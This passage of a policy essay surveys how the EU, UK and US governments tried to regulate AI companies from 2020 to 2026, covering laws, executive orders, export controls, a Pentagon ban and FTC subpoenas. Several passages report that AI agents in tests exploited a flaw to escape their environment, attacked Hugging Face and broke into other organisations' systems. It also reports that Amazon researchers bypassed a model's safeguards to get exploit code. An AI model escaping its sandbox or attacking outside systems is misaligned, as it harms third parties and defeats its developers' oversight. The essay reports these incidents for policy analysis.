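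ChatGPT probably did more than any of these groups to get foundation models into the law, because it gave every member of Parliament a reason to care. The groups supplied wording that legislators could use once they cared. The two-level design and the compute threshold look most like the groups' work. If nobody had raised the subject in 2021, Parliament would quite likely still have acted in 2023, but with less idea of how to separate a dangerous model from an ordinary one. The rules might then have been so broad that France and Germany could have defeated them. This is a guess, and it would be hard to refute an account that gave all the credit to Parliament's negotiators.

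### Criticism in the press

In September 2023 Politico reported that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. Critics objected to the neglect of present harms and the help for big companies, the same two objections that Politico reported from Washington the following month. Hogarth's investments were an obvious target because he had held a stake in Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building AI models.

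The evidence partly supports the critics. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, which both came out of the AI-risk community, among the Taskforce's early partners. The advisory board was more mixed. The seven members named in the report included Paul Christiano, who had spent years on alignment research, but also the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a doctor.

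The charge that big companies benefited looks stronger in London than in Brussels. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the companies got a sympathetic government department and no new law. The critics suffered another setback in February 2025, when the government renamed the institute the AI *Security* Institute and ministers said it wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech.

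In Brussels, a Politico article of November 2022 described the Future of Life Institute as Musk-backed lobbyists, since Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. The institute's critics disliked its interest in far-off catastrophes. Its argument for its amendment didn't depend on catastrophe, because the recruitment firm in Lyon has the same problem whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous. The big developers were also lobbying against the amendment, so it is hard to describe it as a favour to them.

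By October 2026, the complaint about London had changed. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and saw it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

### Posts without powers, and a law that needs staff

People in both cities achieved more than the 2019 advice implied they would. A few dozen people in London got a well-funded institute and access to the prime minister. A smaller number in Brussels helped impose binding duties on companies that were almost all based elsewhere. For European policy at least, where the companies were based mattered less than the person replying to that forum question had assumed.

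The London posts outlasted many American ones. The institute survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister in July 2026, whereas the political appointees in Washington left with their president. Career officials usually keep their jobs after an election. But a minister could close the institute without Parliament's approval, because it is a directorate of the science department and no statute protects it.

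The AI Act is much harder to undo, since Parliament and a large majority of member states would have to agree. But somebody has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is any good, and the Commission had few people who could. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024) urged readers to join the Commission's new AI Office straight away and called it the largest opportunity available. Its author stayed anonymous, explaining that open discussion of such plans could hurt their reputation. That was probably prudent after the press coverage, but secrecy about career plans also makes a network like this look sinister.

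Some of the expertise has come from Britain. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The European Commission lists 60 members, with no more than three from any one country. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh had managed research programmes at FHI before he ran CSER. Stix, Anderljung and Brundage are also members. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

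These advisers work part-time, serve in a personal capacity for two years, and can't open an investigation or fine anyone. The permanent jobs are in the AI Office. In February 2026, forum users were still reading and strongly upvoting a post arguing that more effective altruists should consider working for the EU.

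## How much power governments have had over AI companies since 2020

In early 2026, forum users were still urging one another to join the European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers that August. Those powers gave the EU more formal authority over the leading AI companies than the US or UK government had. The United States had almost no binding federal law on advanced AI, but in June 2026 a US government department took one of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening.

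Before 2023, governments mostly published strategies and guidelines, so there was little evidence to test the expectations of 2017 to 2019 against. Since then, they have tried several of the tools on GovAI's 2021 list and a few that weren't on it.

### The first letters from Brussels

The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine its provider. For a company that sells €50 billion a year, the 3% limit on fines comes to €1.5 billion. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could also restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

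So far the European Commission has sent two sets of letters, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". That wording may matter, because in the parallel procedure for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading.

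In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Both companies' agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, OpenAI was testing on 9 July how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the part of the test environment that fetched software packages, used it to reach the open internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions by the agents. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems through weak passwords or pages that needed no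 login.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered some documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. But it isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. It mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and all these incidents happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the rules don't apply to testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. An office that wants to act would naturally read the rules this way, but on this reading the law starts to apply only after the precautions have failed. Lawyers dispute whether it applies even then, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

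By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and punished nobody, and by early December it had apparently still issued no fine or order. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, and Virkkunen didn't sound reluctant to act. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she accepts that the companies' warnings about human extinction may be partly marketing, but says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

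### What American states managed to pass

California came close to a stricter law in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a very large model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic pressed for amendments that weakened the bill's enforcement, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models even though a smaller one used in a risky setting might do more harm.

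Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Most of the leading companies were already publishing such documents, so the main change is that the state can now fine them for breaking their own rules.

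New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, closer to California's law, and signed it that December with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a law on audits in July 2026, taking up an idea that California had dropped.

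It is too early to say what these laws will do. As of December 2026, nobody had reported that any of them had made a company delay or alter a model. The fines look small beside the companies' resources. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. That is about 80,000 times the maximum Californian fine. A disclosure law can still help officials and journalists learn things they wouldn't otherwise know, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch.

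The federal government, meanwhile, was trying to block state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on a December 2025 order, announced a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with federal priorities. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily suspend certain state laws. Niel Bowerman had advised people to go to Washington because the federal government was so powerful, and by early 2026 it was using some of that power to keep states from regulating AI companies.

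### A reporting rule and an institute

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued in October, made unusual use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Any company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, explain how it was protecting the finished model from theft, and hand over its safety test results.

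The order's training compute threshold was ten times the AI Act's and higher than the estimated compute used to train any model then on sale, so the order applied mainly to future plans. It gave nobody the power to stop a training run. Still, it is the closest the US has come to a federal rule on what AI companies do before they have a product, the stage when the incidents of 2026 happened.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He could end the reporting duty alone because Congress had never voted on it. People close to the network described here had helped to get this real but modest safety measure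 into force quickly.

The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer than the order. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the government's standards agency, with no power over companies. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised the British taskforce, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements letting the institute test their models before release.

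In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to regulation that used national security as a pretext. A year later his department took a model off the market on national security grounds, and CAISI helped return it to the market.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

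On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says he had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities, and developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises the government to require a licence or clearance for new models.

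Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two models that were already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a letter arrived on 12 June. It forbade access by any foreign national, in the US or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

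The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, and Anthropic's way of complying made it worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) independently supports the company's account, reporting that a US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent the letter. The department acted on a finding by Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

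Anthropic considered the finding trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. It also says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The government hasn't published its side, so outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted or knew something it didn't share.

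The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with the testing. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though four weeks earlier the administration had disclaimed any power to approve models.

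This is the clearest case so far of a state making a leading company withdraw and change a system. It also counts against Leung's doubts in 2019 about export controls on AI. PGP users had their own copies of the software, but Fable 5 customers only send requests to computers that Anthropic controls or rents, so one letter to one company could cut off users everywhere. The same letter would not work on a model whose developer has already let people download it. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

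It is harder to say whether safety was the aim. Officials feared that hackers would misuse the model, and they got a better safeguard. But the order as written would have let any American keep using the same technique. Officials apparently used export law because it was available, though it was poorly suited to the problem.

OpenAI got gentler treatment that month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and calls the whole arrangement ad hoc. OpenAI said that such requests shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

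### The Pentagon and the terms of use

In Leung's thesis, purchasing was the power that worked best on aerospace companies, and the Pentagon tried it on Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the talks broke down in February 2026. In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

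The government had a reasonable case in the underlying dispute, because voters can hold an elected government responsible for its armed forces but can't hold a software supplier responsible for them. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The designation also affected Anthropic's business with every other defence contractor.

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and the courts disagreed about them. In August a federal court in California threw out the designation under the first statute, which covers an "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system. The judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith isn't an adversary. The court also found that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

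The second statute is broader and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, whatever the motive. It also decided that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes.

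Under the majority's reasoning, a safeguard that a developer trains into a model can count as a security risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that this would discourage companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court hadn't decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing.

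Anthropic claims the ban lost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept both restrictions. Investors didn't seem to mind much, since they put about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract into its November listing. The former officials also noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its hacking abilities, even though it had just called the company a risk. Leung had expected states to depend more and more on what companies made, and here that dependence limited how much pressure the Pentagon could apply, even as a large customer.

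Here officials were demanding less caution than companies wanted, though people who went into government to make AI safer had mostly imagined them demanding more.

### Subpoenas and a signed promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It can act against practices that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas became public, according to Engadget's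 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Consumer law is an odd fit for these incidents because Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, not a customer whom OpenAI had misled. The FTC's strongest argument may be about advertising, since it also asked for marketing materials. If a company tells the public that it tests its agents in secure conditions and it doesn't, the agency can call that deception. But the agency can punish only broken promises, so a company that promised less would face less legal risk.

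On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles parts of SB 1047, a bill that three of the six companies had opposed and that would have bound them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a breach of the accord as deception, but the FTC's chairman sits on the White House's AI task force.

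### The companies stop themselves

The largest interruptions to AI development in 2026 came from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped most training and testing of its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions, and days later it postponed the release of its next model.

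No government is known to have ordered any of this. That gives some support to Leung's 2018 argument, because the companies saw the problem first and acted even though it hurt them. But they acted only after their agents had attacked real organisations. They also decided for themselves what to pause, for how long, and what would count as fixed, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

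The companies didn't claim that this was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination among companies. OpenAI called for compulsory national rules the same month. These requests weren't purely selfless, since a large company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford. But companies in a race to the bottom would also be expected to make them. In 2019, Jack Clark had described technology companies asking for legislation privately. They were now doing so publicly, but Trump opposed slowing down.

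| Tool | Action and target | Was safety the aim? | What the companies changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 30 others, August 2026 | Partly; many letters were about copyright and training data | No known change to a model |
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 | Yes | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure duties for large developers, from 2026 | Yes | Their published safety rules became binding |
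| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Illinois's audit law | Passed in July 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell |
| 2023 US order | Reports on very large training runs, until January 2025 | Partly, alongside national security | They reported, then no longer had to |
| US institute, now CAISI | Tests by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic | At first; later security and standards | They gave early access |
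| Export controls | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Partly; the stated ground was national security | Anthropic withdrew both for 18 days and added a filter |
| Informal request | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Apparently security | OpenAI limited the first release |
| Purchasing ban | Anthropic, from March 2026 | No | Anthropic lost business and kept its restrictions |
| FTC inquiry | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Consumer protection | Nothing known |
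| White House accord | Six companies signed, September 2026 | Partly | Promises only |

### Unused power or lost power

There is a fairly strong case that governments had the power and chose not to use it. No leading AI company is known to have defied a binding order. Anthropic switched off its newest models within hours of a Commerce Department order over one narrow technique, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. Some part of the federal government could presumably have done something comparable after agents attacked Hugging Face a month later. The limits on American action mostly came from people in office. Newsom vetoed a bill that the legislature had passed, and Trump revoked one order and weakened another. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump explaining in May that he didn't want to do anything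 to get in the way of America's lead.

Others would say that the companies' wealth had reduced governments' power before anyone could use it. The industry fought SB 1047, and the maximum fines in New York's RAISE Act fell by 90% between the legislature's version and the final law. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so AI money funded both sides. In Europe, France and Germany had already fought to soften the AI Act on behalf of far smaller companies.

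Public opinion gives the second reading some support. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A government that wanted only to please voters would probably have done more, though people can tell a pollster that an issue is important and still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

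The two readings are hard to separate because lobbying leaves a government's legal authority intact but changes what officials want to do with it, or how much trouble they expect if they use it. Newsom chose to veto the bill, and the companies that opposed it also got what they wanted. Nobody can tell whether his own judgment or their opposition mattered more without knowing what he would have done if the industry had not objected. Trump's fear of losing to China looks sincere and would probably have made him resist regulation anyway, but it is also the argument that companies opposed to regulation like best.

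Wealth has made small fines and government contracts nearly useless for influencing the largest AI companies, much as the people writing in 2019 expected. But it did not protect Anthropic from an order to stop. Governments could therefore still shut a model down, but they had much less everyday power to get a company to test more carefully.

That everyday work takes expertise, and most of that expertise was still in the companies. Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic designed the fix, and the government's own specialists appear in the account mainly as reviewers of the safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic then wrote to the companies to ask what had happened. An official who understood the models could have asked earlier how OpenAI kept its test agents off the internet. But after January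 2025, no federal rule required OpenAI even to tell the government that it was training a new model.
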